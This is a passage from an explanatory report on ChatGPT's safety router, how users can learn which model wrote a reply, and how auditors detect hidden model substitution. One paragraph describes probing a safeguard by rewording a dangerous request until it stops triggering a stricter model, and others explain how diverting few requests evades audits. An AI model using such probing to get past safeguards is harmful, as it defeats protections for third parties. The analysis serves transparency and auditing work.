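The formula could understate the failure rate if it uses each model's average over all messages. Messages that mention suicide plainly are the easiest to detect and probably also the easiest to answer well. The router may miss the indirect ones, which the default model is also more likely to mishandle. If the default model fails on 15% of the missed messages instead of 10%, the overall failure rate at 60% detection rises from 5.2% to 7.2%. A proper test should therefore measure r₁ on the messages the router caught and r₀ on those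 it missed.

Measuring d is laborious because reviewers also have to look for sensitive messages among those the router didn't flag. OpenAI's estimates for its three areas add up to at most 0.09% of messages, with some overlap, so reviewers would have to read about 110,000 randomly chosen messages to find 100 sensitive ones. A language model could first narrow down the messages to review, but it might miss the same indirect ones as the router.

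OpenAI could measure the effect of the switch itself by having both models privately answer messages that the system flags, then asking clinicians to compare the replies without knowing which model wrote which. Nobody in distress would have to go without the safer model. OpenAI already does something similar when it has a new model rewrite the last reply in old conversations.

OpenAI has not published a comparison of people with and without safety routing, or the router's detection rate or false alarm rate. It has published a roughly similar comparison for another safeguard, safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In May 2026, it reported that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without these summaries.

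### Why harmless messages set off the switch

When sensitive messages are rare, needless switches can easily outnumber correct ones, as in the earlier example of acute distress. OpenAI acknowledged the same problem when measuring unsafe conversations, and we can start a broader example from its estimates of how common such conversations are.

Suppose that 1,500 messages in a million are sensitive, and that a system detects 90% of them with a false alarm rate of 1%. It correctly flags 1,350 messages. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500, or 9,985. The system therefore switches models 11,335 times, and only about 12% of those switches involve a sensitive message.

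The assumption of 1,500 sensitive messages in a million is high. It matches OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but most of those users' messages are about other things. OpenAI's message estimates allow at most 900 sensitive messages in a million, and at that rate the share of switches that are correct falls to 7.5%.

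With a false alarm rate of 1%, someone who sends 50 harmless messages a day would have about a 40% chance of at least one needless switch each day, if the errors are independent. People who write fiction or talk warmly to a persona would probably see more of these switches. Even a fairly accurate detector could therefore have produced the complaints of September 2025. Only the missing error rates could show whether OpenAI's detector was that accurate.

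The number of needless switches depends far more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate. If OpenAI reduced false alarms from 1% to 0.1% in the first example, needless switches would fall from nearly 10,000 per million messages to about 1,000, and 57% of all switches would be correct. Raising detection from 90% to 100% would add only 150 correct switches. Those 150 could still matter more than the needless switches avoided, since each may involve a person in danger.

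The harm from a false alarm depends on which model the user is switched to. If that model answers ordinary questions equally well, the user loses little. The October version of GPT-5 Instant answered them about as well as the August version, with slightly more factual errors on OpenAI's test of short questions. But a user who had picked GPT-4o for its manner lost that manner when switched.

### Can the switch itself do harm?

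A man who has talked to GPT-4o every evening for months might tell it, for the first time, that he wants to die. If the next reply comes from another model, with a different tone and a crisis line, he may think he said something wrong and stop talking about it. If ChatGPT then returns to GPT-4o for the following message, the familiar tone comes back as if nothing had happened.

People with a strong attachment to the chatbot are the most likely to react this way, and they are also among the people OpenAI wants to protect. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users may show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It reasonably wants its models to encourage these users to value their relationships with other people, but a sudden change in the chatbot's voice could feel to them like losing a relationship.

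OpenAI recognises that people notice such changes, since it did not want its thinking slider to feel like a switch to a model "with its own tone or style". The complaints about safety routing show that many users disliked the switches, but not that the switches harmed them, and most people who complained publicly did not say they had been in a crisis. There seems to be no published study of whether people in distress fared better or worse after a change of model.

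A familiar tone can also be part of the problem. If a chatbot has spent weeks agreeing that someone's neighbours are spying on them, another warm, agreeable reply may be the worst one it can give. In one of OpenAI's examples of a good reply, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model says plainly that no aircraft can do this, then suggests simple ways to calm down and asks what feels most frightening. The reply contradicts the user without becoming cold. This suggests that OpenAI could make the switch less jarring by training the model that takes over to keep the conversation's tone while changing the substance.

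OpenAI could test part of this in its simulated conversations by changing the model halfway through and checking whether the simulated user becomes less willing to talk. However, a simulated user may not react as a lonely person would. Data from real conversations would be more convincing but hard to interpret, because someone who closes the app after a switch may have felt rejected or may have followed the reply's suggestion to phone a friend.

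## What does ChatGPT tell users about the model that answered?

A user who suspects that a change of model spoiled a conversation must first find out which model wrote the reply. ChatGPT has offered five clues since GPT-5 came out, but only the first appears in full on OpenAI's help page of November 27, 2026.

| Clue | What it can show | Evidence that it still existed in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
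| Menu label | The model or setting that the user selected | The November help page explains it |
| Thinking trace | That a model reasoned about the message | A June help page describes it; the November page mentions thinking but no trace |
| Name beside the retry button | The model that wrote that reply | News report from August 2025; the November page does not mention it |
| Data sent to the browser | An internal label for the model that wrote the reply | Users' reports from September 2025; the November page does not mention it |
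| ChatGPT's answer when asked | A name for the model now answering | Anyone can ask, but OpenAI's promise of an answer dates from autumn 2025 |

### What the menu shows

The menu shows the user's selection, but the same selection can lead to different models. In late November 2026, some subscribers had a new menu in which "Latest" ran GPT-6.2 from Instant to Extra High. Others had an older menu in which "GPT-6" ran GPT-6 Sol. MacRumors (2026) reported the arrival of GPT-6.2 Sol in ordinary chats on November 23. A subscriber who left the menu on its newest option all autumn could therefore have gone from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol in October and to GPT-6.2 in November.

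People who want to stay on one model can select GPT-5.6 Sol by name, and OpenAI's updates to "Latest" do not move them.

Users can learn least from the menu after they reach a limit. OpenAI kept fallback models such as GPT-5.4 mini out of the menu, so subscribers could not select them to see how they answered. The November help page didn't name the model that takes over after a Thinking limit. ChatGPT shows when an allowance resets, if it has that information, so an attentive subscriber may realise that a limit has taken effect. The reset time doesn't show which model took over or at which reply. OpenAI could ask users before switching models, as it did in Codex in late 2025, when it offered a smaller model to people who had used 90% of their allowance.

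When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models on March 11, 2026, existing conversations with them continued on GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking or GPT-5.4 Pro. A long conversation can therefore contain replies from several generations of models. The model menu applies to the next message and does not show where one model replaced another.

### Thinking traces, reply labels and browser data

A thinking trace is a display of the model's reasoning shown with an answer. In June 2026, subscribers who selected Thinking always saw one, even when the reasoning was short. OpenAI cautioned that if ChatGPT switched a message from Instant to Thinking automatically, the trace might not appear when the reasoning was brief. A reply without a trace could therefore have come from either model. Response time would not have helped users much in telling the two apart, since brief reasoning takes little time.

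Traces have become weaker evidence of which model answered since then, because GPT-6 Sol works at every level from Instant to Extra High. A trace now shows that the model reasoned, but not that a different model answered. GPT-6 can also start its answer while it is still thinking.

The format of a reply gives other hints. GPT-6 can include calculators and other interactive elements in its answers at settings from Instant to Extra High, but the Pro option cannot, so a reply with a working bill splitter probably didn't come from Astra. These hints are easy to misread because OpenAI gave every plan interactive flashcards two weeks before GPT-6 Sol reached ordinary chats.

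A label on the reply itself would be much better. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*, ChatGPT had one soon after GPT-5's launch. Users who held the pointer over the Regenerate button saw exactly which model had written the answer. The old macOS app had a "See Details" option that listed the models used in a conversation, according to a user in the forum thread *What models are my custom GPTs using?*, but such a list doesn't show which model wrote each reply.

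OpenAI's June 2026 instructions for retrying a reply on the web and on phones covered which icon to press but didn't mention a model name, though the label beside the retry button may still exist. Three months earlier, TechRadar's *ChatGPT might not be using the model you think* warned that users might not be told which model handled a request, and that two people with identical screens could be using different systems.

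The label gpt-5-chat-safety in Lex's September 2025 analysis came from the data that ChatGPT sends to the browser. Unlike the menu, this data can record what the server did with a particular message. But OpenAI wrote the labels for its own engineers. It can rename or remove them without notice, and outsiders have to guess what they mean. Few people would think to look for them in a browser's developer tools, and phone apps offer no easy way to see them.

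### Why asking the model is unreliable

When users discovered the safety router, Turley promised in a statement, which Willison reproduced, that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. OpenAI repeated the promise on October 3, 2025. The November 2026 help page does not include that promise.

A model can reliably identify itself only if someone has given it the right name. It learns mainly by predicting text, most of which people wrote before the model existed. That text includes many conversations in which a chatbot introduces itself as ChatGPT or Claude, so a model that hasn't been given its own name may use one of those.

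Developers have two ways to correct this. They can train the model on examples in which it gives its proper name, but those examples go out of date if the company sells the model under another name. Or they can put the name in the hidden instructions that accompany each conversation. For instance, when the server chooses GPT-6 Sol, it sends the user's message with a line that identifies the model as GPT-6 Sol, and the model repeats that name.

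The second method can be completely accurate if the product writes the line after the router chooses a model. If the product writes it beforehand, a rerouted message carries the wrong name, and the new model will probably repeat it without expressing doubt. OpenAI did not specify in its promise how ChatGPT gets the name.

Users can build custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions, and those instructions can also affect what ChatGPT says about its model. One forum user advised against asking ChatGPT about its model at all, saying that it answers incorrectly and that a custom GPT's instructions could make it claim to be Anthropic's Claude.

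Researchers have found such mistakes in many models. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) uses the term "self-identification confusion" for a model claiming to be another model when asked directly. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. *STEMMA* (2026) used prompts designed to make models misstate their identity, and most of the wrong answers were Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, probably because those companies' chatbots appear so often in training text.

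Reasoning models do better, but only at naming the family they belong to, such as GPT or Claude. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 through their developer interfaces. The models named the correct family in 314 of 320 trials but never gave their exact model name. Every model that could answer in ChatGPT is a GPT, so the family name doesn't tell a user whether GPT-6 Sol or a small fallback model answered.

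A user of Antigravity, Google's programming tool, described this kind of error in the forum thread *How can we verify which model Antigravity actually used*. The user had selected Claude Opus 4.5, but when asked, the model gave an uncertain answer that it was Sonnet, another Claude model. Either the answer was wrong or Antigravity had switched models, and the user could not tell which from the answer alone.

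None of these results measures how often ChatGPT correctly names the model that answered. With good instructions, it could be right nearly every time. OpenAI could easily publish the figure, because it knows which model receives each question and can compare that with the name in the reply.

### The question may reach a different model

OpenAI promised to name the model that is currently active, but users usually want to know which model wrote an earlier reply. An accurate answer can therefore mislead them if a different model wrote that reply.

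Suppose a subscriber mentions a death in the family, and the safety router sends that one message to another model. The reply feels cold, so the subscriber asks, "Which model are you?" The question contains nothing sensitive, so the router sends it to the model the subscriber selected. The reply correctly names that model, and the subscriber wrongly concludes that the earlier message wasn't switched.

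The opposite error is also possible. The Decoder, drawing on Lex's analysis, reported that questions about the model's persona or awareness could trigger a switch to the safety model. Someone who asks ChatGPT what it really is might then get an answer from that model, even though an ordinary model wrote all the earlier replies.

The model can't look back through the conversation to find out which model wrote an earlier reply. It receives the replies as text, which doesn't include the model's name unless the product adds a note to each one. Users can do slightly better by including the question "Which model are you?" in their original request, so that the same model handles both. But the added question may change how the router classifies the message.

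### When OpenAI's own pages disagree

Free and Go users cannot select a Luna model from a menu, so they depend on OpenAI's website to learn which one they are using. In autumn 2026, the website's release notes listed GPT-6 Luna, but its help page listed GPT-5.6 Luna.

Moon (2026) reported on October 8 in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* that the new models were reaching every plan. But at the end of October, OpenAI's help page still listed the older Luna as the model for both ordinary replies and the Think button. The release notes up to October 30 contained no correction, and the help page was the same on November 27.

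Outdated text is the most likely explanation. The November page still described GPT-5.6 Luna as "becoming" the default for free users, although that change was new in August. OpenAI has left old instructions in place before. In June, its help page for GPT-5.5 told people to use GPT-5.5 Thinking for Canvas, an editing tool, although OpenAI had announced on May 28 that the model would no longer offer it. However, when OpenAI revised the help page for GPT-6.2 in November, it rewrote an answer about existing model selections but kept the answer's final sentence, which was about GPT-5.6 Luna. The rollout may also have been slow or incomplete, in which case each page was correct for some users.

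OpenAI tested whether its models avoid encouraging emotional dependence in users under 18, and gave GPT-5.6 Luna a score of 0.927 and GPT-6 Luna 0.734, according to *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. If these scores are the share of acceptable replies, the unacceptable share rose from 7.3% to 26.6%. Parents of a teenager on the free plan could not tell from OpenAI's pages which score applied to the model their child was using.

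### Why it matters which model answered

Suppose a doctor collects 50 screenshots of dangerous advice from ChatGPT. If all 50 came from one small fallback model, OpenAI could fix the problem by retraining or replacing it. If they came from five models, the fault might lie in the shared instructions or filters. OpenAI can presumably check its records to see which model wrote each reply, but a doctor, journalist or regulator working from the screenshots can't.

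Researchers who study the app have a similar problem. Suppose they compare Instant with Thinking, whose true error rates are 20% and 10%. If ChatGPT silently sends 30% of the Instant group's questions to Thinking, that group's error rate becomes 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% = 17%, and the measured difference shrinks from 10 points to 7. This assumes that ChatGPT chooses those questions at random. A real router is meant to send the hard ones, which would lower the Instant group's error rate further. The Antigravity user wanted to run comparisons of this kind and asked for a log of the model selected, the model that ran, the reason for any fallback and an identifier for each request. A ChatGPT researcher would need much the same information, plus the thinking level.

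The model's name can help other users judge how far to trust an answer. In August 2026, OpenAI tested its new models on financial, medical and legal questions. Answers with at least one factual error were 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). If GPT-5.5 Instant made such errors in 10% of its answers, Luna would make them in 3.8% and Sol in 3.2%. On these questions, a fallback to the previous generation would matter much more than the difference between a free and a paid plan.

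A label can also help people understand a change they have already noticed. OpenAI acknowledges on a page about model changes that losing a familiar model can be frustrating or disappointing, especially for people who relied on it in stressful moments.

### The case against a label on every reply

Most people don't want this information. TechRadar argued that casual users want results and are happy to let the system handle the details, and The Decoder observed that users had largely ignored the model switcher. A line such as "GPT-5.6 Sol, August version, Medium" under every reply would mean little to them. OpenAI has spent more than a year trying to remove names like these from the screen.

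But people who ignore a menu may still need a record later, just as toaster owners may need a serial number if the manufacturer issues a recall. ChatGPT could also avoid the clutter by showing the details only to those who open a reply's menu, much as it did in August 2025.

Model labels can confuse users. Some may read "mini" as a warning and repeat a question until a larger model's name appears, even when the small model's answer was right. They may also assume the newest model is the safest, although Luna's score on teenagers' emotional dependence fell with the new version. These problems are a stronger reason to explain the names well than to hide them, because users who can't see which model answered also guess. In September 2025, many of them guessed that OpenAI was cheating them.

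The security objection is more serious. Someone who wants dangerous help could send 20 versions of a request, note which ones were labeled as answered by a stricter model, and keep rewording until the request no longer triggered the switch. Each label would reveal a little more about where the safeguard's threshold lies. A person who knows which model is answering can also choose tricks that have worked on it before.

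OpenAI weakened this objection when it promised that ChatGPT would name the active model on request. If ChatGPT answers accurately, a patient attacker can get the same information by adding the question to each attempt. Ordinary users who don't think to ask, or who ask one message too late, miss this information. A label can also name the model without giving the reason for a switch. For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, OpenAI could leave the name off the screen and keep it in records that investigators can request.

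In *Make ChatGPT's Model Switching More Visible & Intuitive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked for a label before every reply and a dividing line where the free allowance for the better model ran out. The dividing line would suit most people better because it appears only when something changes. Together with fuller details in each reply's menu, it would cover nearly all the uses above with little inconvenience to anyone else.

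A label identifying the model that answered would have to include the thinking level and version as well as the name, because OpenAI has used the name GPT-5.6 Sol for two versions at once. Even that label would be OpenAI's own account of what its servers did, and users could check it only against the reply.

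## Can outsiders identify the model by testing its answers?

Outsiders can often show that two services behave differently, and under good conditions they can identify the model behind one of them. They need many answers to do this because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so one strange reply from ChatGPT could still come from the usual model. Testers therefore send the same prompts many times to the service and to a known copy of the model, called the reference, and test whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source.

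### Comparing two sets of answers

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed this idea for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies run these models for paying customers and can save money by compressing them without telling anyone. A tester can run the original model and compare its answers with those from the company's version.

The main version of the test uses 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of text from Wikipedia. The tester collects about ten answers to each prompt from both sources, or 250 answers from each, and limits every answer to 50 tokens. A program then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. Leaving out a scaling factor, the distance between the two sources is

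distance = (average matches within the reference) + (average matches within the service) − 2 × (average matches between them)

Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two service answers match at 14, and a reference answer and a service answer match at 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If both sources ran the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

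Chance can produce some distance. To find out how much, the program mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and calculates the distance between the groups. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a distance as large as the real one, the test flags the service.

The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of a model. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three-quarters of swaps between some closely related models in Meta's Llama family.

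In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that sold access to Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. They flagged 11 services whose answers differed from those of Meta's published models, but the tests could not determine why. For example, answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B were about as far from the original's as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Perplexity could have replaced the model or only changed how it ran.

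### Methods that failed against a careful company

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several ways to detect model substitution by companies that try to hide it. The hardest substitute to detect was a compressed copy of the same model. A text classifier that had told different models apart about 98% of the time in earlier work did no better than guessing when it had to tell the copy from the original. Asking the model for its name didn't help, because the copy gives the same name as the original, and benchmark scores barely differed between the two.

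Requiring exact matches had the opposite problem, because a tester would have accused every honest company. On 100 test questions, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from a local copy of the model, even with the random choice of words turned off. In theory, that setting should make the same model always give the same answer, but differences in hardware and software probably changed the results.

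Gao and colleagues' test worked on the larger models when every answer came from the compressed copy. When the copy supplied only 20% of the answers, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, which is no better than its false alarm rate. A dishonest company could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the right model.

### Why diverting a few requests hides a substitute

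If a service diverts one request in twenty to another model, a tester who collects 100 answers will get about five from the substitute. The number of answers needed to detect the substitution depends on how much the substitute's answers differ from the expected model's.

In an invented example, a tester repeatedly asks for a random digit. The expected model returns 7 in 40% of its answers and the substitute in 60%. If the substitute handles every request, the tester sees about 60 sevens in 100 answers instead of 40. If it handles one request in twenty, the expected share is 0.95 × 40% + 0.05 × 60% = 41%. The count in 100 answers typically varies by about five above or below the expected number, so the tester cannot distinguish one extra seven from chance.

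Suppose the tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the substitute. The tester needs about 37 answers if the substitute handles every request, and about 15,000 if it handles one in twenty. In the second case, the difference in the share of sevens is 20 times smaller, so the tester needs 20², or 400, times as many answers. Gao and colleagues' distance also shrinks by a factor of 400, so a distance of 8 under full replacement becomes 0.02.

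Testing is much easier if the substitute does something the expected model almost never does. Suppose the substitute spells out the number as a word half the time. Five answers then give a better than 95% chance of seeing a spelled-out number if the substitute handles every request, but the tester needs 119 answers if it handles only one in twenty. The chance of a false alarm over those 119 answers stays below 5% only if the expected model spells out the number less than about once in 2,400 answers.

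Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) derived both rules in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* and tested them with requests for random numbers and strings. For typical pairs of clearly different commercial models, about 64 answers were enough to detect a service that diverted 5% of requests, 32 for 10%, 16 for 20% and 8 for 40%. Closely related models were much harder to tell apart.

Honest companies make the problem worse, because they also run the same model with different settings and hidden instructions. A fair test has to tolerate those differences. When *API-TAIL* (2026) adjusted Gao and colleagues' test to do so, it caught none of the services that diverted 10% of requests, even with 200 requests per audit. The paper's own method uses a local copy of the claimed model to score how surprising each answer is, corrects for shifts that affect all the answers, and counts the remaining outliers.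 With 200 short answers from a service that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B, it detected substitutes at these rates:

| Substitute | 5% diverted | 10% diverted | 25% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 29% | 83% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 76% | 100% | 100% |

The same substitute model can be easy or hard to detect depending on who runs it. With longer answers and default settings, when 10% of requests were diverted to one company's copy of Qwen3.6-27B, the method detected it 69% of the time, but it never detected diversion to the copy on the developer's own platform.

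### Naming a model from short answers

A fingerprinting test compares a service's answers with those of a library of known models and picks the closest match. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) used requests for one-word answers, such as "Name a poet". Most models often give the same few answers, but each also has unusual answers that it repeats. One answer to each of 40 questions identified the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials.

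Parikh then checked 96 services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, for $7.20 in total. Ninety-two matched the model they claimed to run. One of the others, sold as Llama 4 Maverick, matched Google's Gemma 4. Two of its three replies also gave its name as Gemma 4, and the token counts on its bills were exactly those Gemma 4 would produce. The company replied that it was running Llama 4 Maverick but did not address the token counts. This case is strong because two other kinds of evidence agree with the fingerprint.

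Another service looked like the older Kimi K2 instead of the Kimi K2.5 it claimed to run. It probably did run Kimi K2.5 but with reasoning turned off, since other companies' copies of Kimi K2.5 also looked like Kimi K2 in that setting. The remaining two cases are unresolved.

Unofficial resellers did far worse. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 services from three resellers that did not disclose where their answers came from, and 11 failed the fingerprint check. They caution that a match is evidence of which model ran but not proof, and that a service can pass one day and change models the next.

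Checking whether a service uses the model it claims is easier than identifying an unknown model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared one-word answers from 165 models. Its check of claimed models had an error rate of 7.3%, but it named a model's family correctly only 59.5% of the time. *KBF* (2026) asked about facts at the edge of what a model knows. It detected all 155 substitutions it tested and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of the right model. These results show that testing works well when an auditor has a reliable reference and the service sends most requests to one model.

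### Why ChatGPT is harder to test

OpenAI does not release the parameters of the models in ChatGPT, so the closest available comparison is a similarly named model in its developer interface. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with their closest matches in the developer interfaces. The developer versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. Adding publicly circulated copies of the chatbots' hidden instructions and changing the settings did not reliably close the gap. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat app as through the developer interface. ChatGPT's instructions, safety routing or a different version of the model could explain this, and finding a difference does not show which one caused it.

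Hidden instructions also change fingerprints. A one-line instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant" lowered the accuracy of Parikh's method by 6 to 9 percentage points, and a made-up persona lowered it by 9 to 16. ChatGPT's instructions are presumably much longer, and its memory can add details about the user. The Kimi result suggests that thinking levels make identification harder too, since GPT-6 Sol might look like one model at Instant and another at High.

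Earlier messages in a conversation can also mislead these tests. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a model that takes over a conversation picks up the previous model's style. When Claude Haiku replaced Claude Sonnet partway through, a classifier's detection rate fell from 87% to 54%. Long conversations also changed models' answers even when the model had not been replaced. Gemma, for instance, went from choosing 3 as its random digit in 94% of its answers to choosing 7 in 77%. When Tian compared such answers with ones from new conversations, Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged each of the nine models in at least 55% of trials.

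Tian proposes sending the same conversation to the official model several times and checking whether the suspect reply stands out from its answers. With four reference answers for each of four replies, this caught 81% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest conversations. But it requires official access to the claimed model with the same settings, which a ChatGPT user doesn't have. It also works poorly on a safety switch that lasts for one message, because there is only one reply to test. With four references, an honest reply will be the least typical of the five answers one time in five by chance. To keep false alarms at 5%, the test can flag only a quarter of the replies that rank as least typical, so it can catch at most 25% of substitutions from a single reply. More references raise this limit, but the test can still catch only replies that stand out from the references.

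Collecting enough answers can also be slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 messages every three hours to stay within the chatbots' limits and avoid bot detection. At that pace, the 15,000 answers in the random-digit example would take one account more than 12 days, and OpenAI might update the model in that time.

### Finding the messages that trigger a switch

A router picks a model based on a message's content, so a test made of harmless questions will mostly measure the default model. A prompt like "Name a poet" is unlikely to trigger safety routing. A tester could get a perfect match on all 40 questions even if ChatGPT sent every message about suicide to another model.

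The tester therefore has to use messages that might trigger the switch. Sending the same message with different models selected in the menu is a better test than comparing answers to a distressed message and a neutral one, which any model would answer differently. In September 2025, for example, someone could have sent one neutral and one distressed message 100 times each with GPT-4o selected, then done the same with GPT-5. If the answers to the neutral message clearly differed between the two selections but the answers to the distressed one were indistinguishable, the router may have sent the distressed message to the same model under both selections. Repeating one message also reduces the dilution problem, because the router will probably treat identical messages alike.

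However, two models trained on the same rules may answer a distressed message similarly, even if ChatGPT hasn't switched between them. The tester could check this by sending the message to both models through the developer interface, though they might behave differently there than in ChatGPT. Also, because OpenAI's safety context draws on earlier conversations, ChatGPT may treat the hundredth distressed message from one account differently from the first, which would make repeated tests less reliable.

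Testing is more promising for the free plan's ordinary model, which is either GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-6 Luna according to OpenAI's pages. Parikh's library includes both, and choosing between two models is easier than choosing among 94. A tester could ask the 96 questions in Parikh's full list several times in new chats and see which model fits the answers better. Because the two models are closely related and ChatGPT adds its own instructions, only a large and repeatable difference would be good evidence.

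Testers can also compare a service's answers with those it gave at an earlier date. Someone who had collected answers from ChatGPT's Extended setting in December 2025 might have noticed when OpenAI accidentally shortened that setting's thinking time in January 2026. Repeated tests can establish that ChatGPT's behaviour changed between two dates, or that it differs between two plans or menu settings, but the cause could be a different model, a new instruction or less thinking.

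### Can a test name the model behind one reply?

A flag on a single reply usually cannot identify the model that wrote it, even when that model is in the library. The classifier that caught 54% of Claude Haiku's replies after a switch might also wrongly flag 5% of Claude Sonnet's as Haiku's. If Haiku writes one reply in twenty and Sonnet writes the rest, the classifier would flag 27 of Haiku's 50 replies in every 1,000, and about 48 of Sonnet's 950. Only 36% of the roughly 75 flagged replies would come from Haiku.

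A library also cannot contain a model that its maker has never offered separately. If the label gpt-5-chat-safety referred to such a model, a fingerprinting test would have matched its answers to the most similar model in the library and given the wrong name. Zhang, Zhang and Qin's method can report that a model is unknown instead of forcing a match, but the user still wouldn't learn the model's name.

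When the wording of a reply isn't enough to identify the model, other records can help. In a test, *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) detected a secret change of model from the number of tokens the service reported for each message, but ChatGPT subscribers pay by the month and don't receive a bill for each message showing this number. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) instead uses summaries of a model's reasoning, because similar models' answers overlap so much. This could help only with replies that come with a thinking trace.

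### What would prove which model ran

If the company provided token probabilities, they would give testers a much stronger signal than text. They show the probability the model assigned to each token, including tokens that were not selected, so they can reveal a compressed copy whose answers look the same as the original's. Cai and colleagues found that using these probabilities was the best software method, although the values vary slightly with hardware and software. Testers would still need a copy of the model for comparison.

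Secure hardware could let a provider prove which model is running without releasing it. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that can sign a statement about the software and model running inside it. In Cai and colleagues' test with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced tokens produced per second by less than 3% and increased the delay before the first token by 16%, from 68 to 79 milliseconds.

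OpenAI could publish a digital fingerprint of each model's parameters in its system card and attach a signed statement to each reply. A user's software could then check that the reply came from the model OpenAI had tested. Users would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and the signed statement would also have to cover the software that connects each reply to the model. Outsiders cannot add such a system, because the signature has to come from the machine that runs the model.

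## What do Codex and Claude tell users when a safeguard changes the model?

A company can use an on-screen notice, without special hardware, to tell people that a different model has answered. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both faced complaints that they had quietly given paying users weaker answers. Users of both companies' products later got notices.

The safeguards behind these complaints move a request to a model that is worse at the task. They apply when a request to Claude or to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, looks like an attempt to break into computers or make a pathogen. Even if the second model answers, it should be less help to an attacker. These safeguards are meant to protect other people, whereas ChatGPT's handling of distress is supposed to help the user by moving them to a model that will conduct the conversation better.

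The weaker model may give unsafe answers more often. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna gave unsafe answers to the most severe biology requests 27 times as often as the far more capable GPT-6 Astra. Based on this result alone, moving such requests from Astra to Luna would reduce the expected harm only if an unsafe answer from Astra were more than 27 times as dangerous as one from Luna. That may well be true for biological weapons.

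False alarms are also worse for users in Codex than in ChatGPT. A programmer whom Codex mistakes for an attacker gets a less capable model by design, while someone whom ChatGPT wrongly treats as distressed may get a reply from a model that is about as good.

### How Codex users found GPT-5.2 in their logs

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes it as the first model OpenAI had directly trained to find software vulnerabilities. It was also the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model could automate a whole attack. As a precaution, OpenAI's systems might route requests with "elevated cyber risk" to GPT-5.2, an older model that is less capable in cybersecurity.

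Such requests are hard to sort because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published the same day, gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which someone could ask in order to fix the code or to break in. OpenAI warned that its classifiers might affect people doing legitimate security work while it adjusted them.

A week later, a Pro subscriber noticed that Codex had become much slower in the afternoon and felt very different from that morning. The subscriber turned on Codex's logs and posted an extract on the programmers' forum Hacker News, in *Ask HN* (2026). The log entry for a completed response from February 12 listed the model as gpt-5.2-2025-12-11.

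The log entry is much better evidence than slowness alone, which can have other causes. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, another user had found the new model about three times slower than its predecessor and suspected heavy demand. The log entry is still OpenAI's own account of what ran, but from one line the subscriber learned what a fingerprinting test would have needed dozens of replies to estimate. The subscriber had to guess the reason for the switch because the entry didn't include it.

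OpenAI had said in its announcement that such switches could happen, just as it had announced ChatGPT's safety routing before users discovered it. In both cases, users had no clear sign of when it was happening.

Some of the switches were mistakes. In a Hacker News thread that usefulposter started, a commenter wrote that a bug had caused OpenAI to wrongly flag some users for cyber abuse and that the company seemed to have fixed it, but did not say how many accounts were affected. Another commenter said that charging for one model and supplying a worse one without consent was stealing.

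People could regain access by verifying their identity on an OpenAI website. According to a user in *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, this required a government ID and a selfie video, on top of a $2,400-a-year subscription. The subscriber who found GPT-5.2 in the log later reported that the rerouting had returned despite verification. It is unclear from this one report whether the verification had failed or a new request had triggered the safeguard.

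An identity check makes some sense when a request is ambiguous, because who is asking may be the best evidence of what they intend. It is a poor remedy for a software bug, because a user whom OpenAI flagged by mistake had to hand over biometric data to get back a model they had already paid for.

### From rerouting to extra checks

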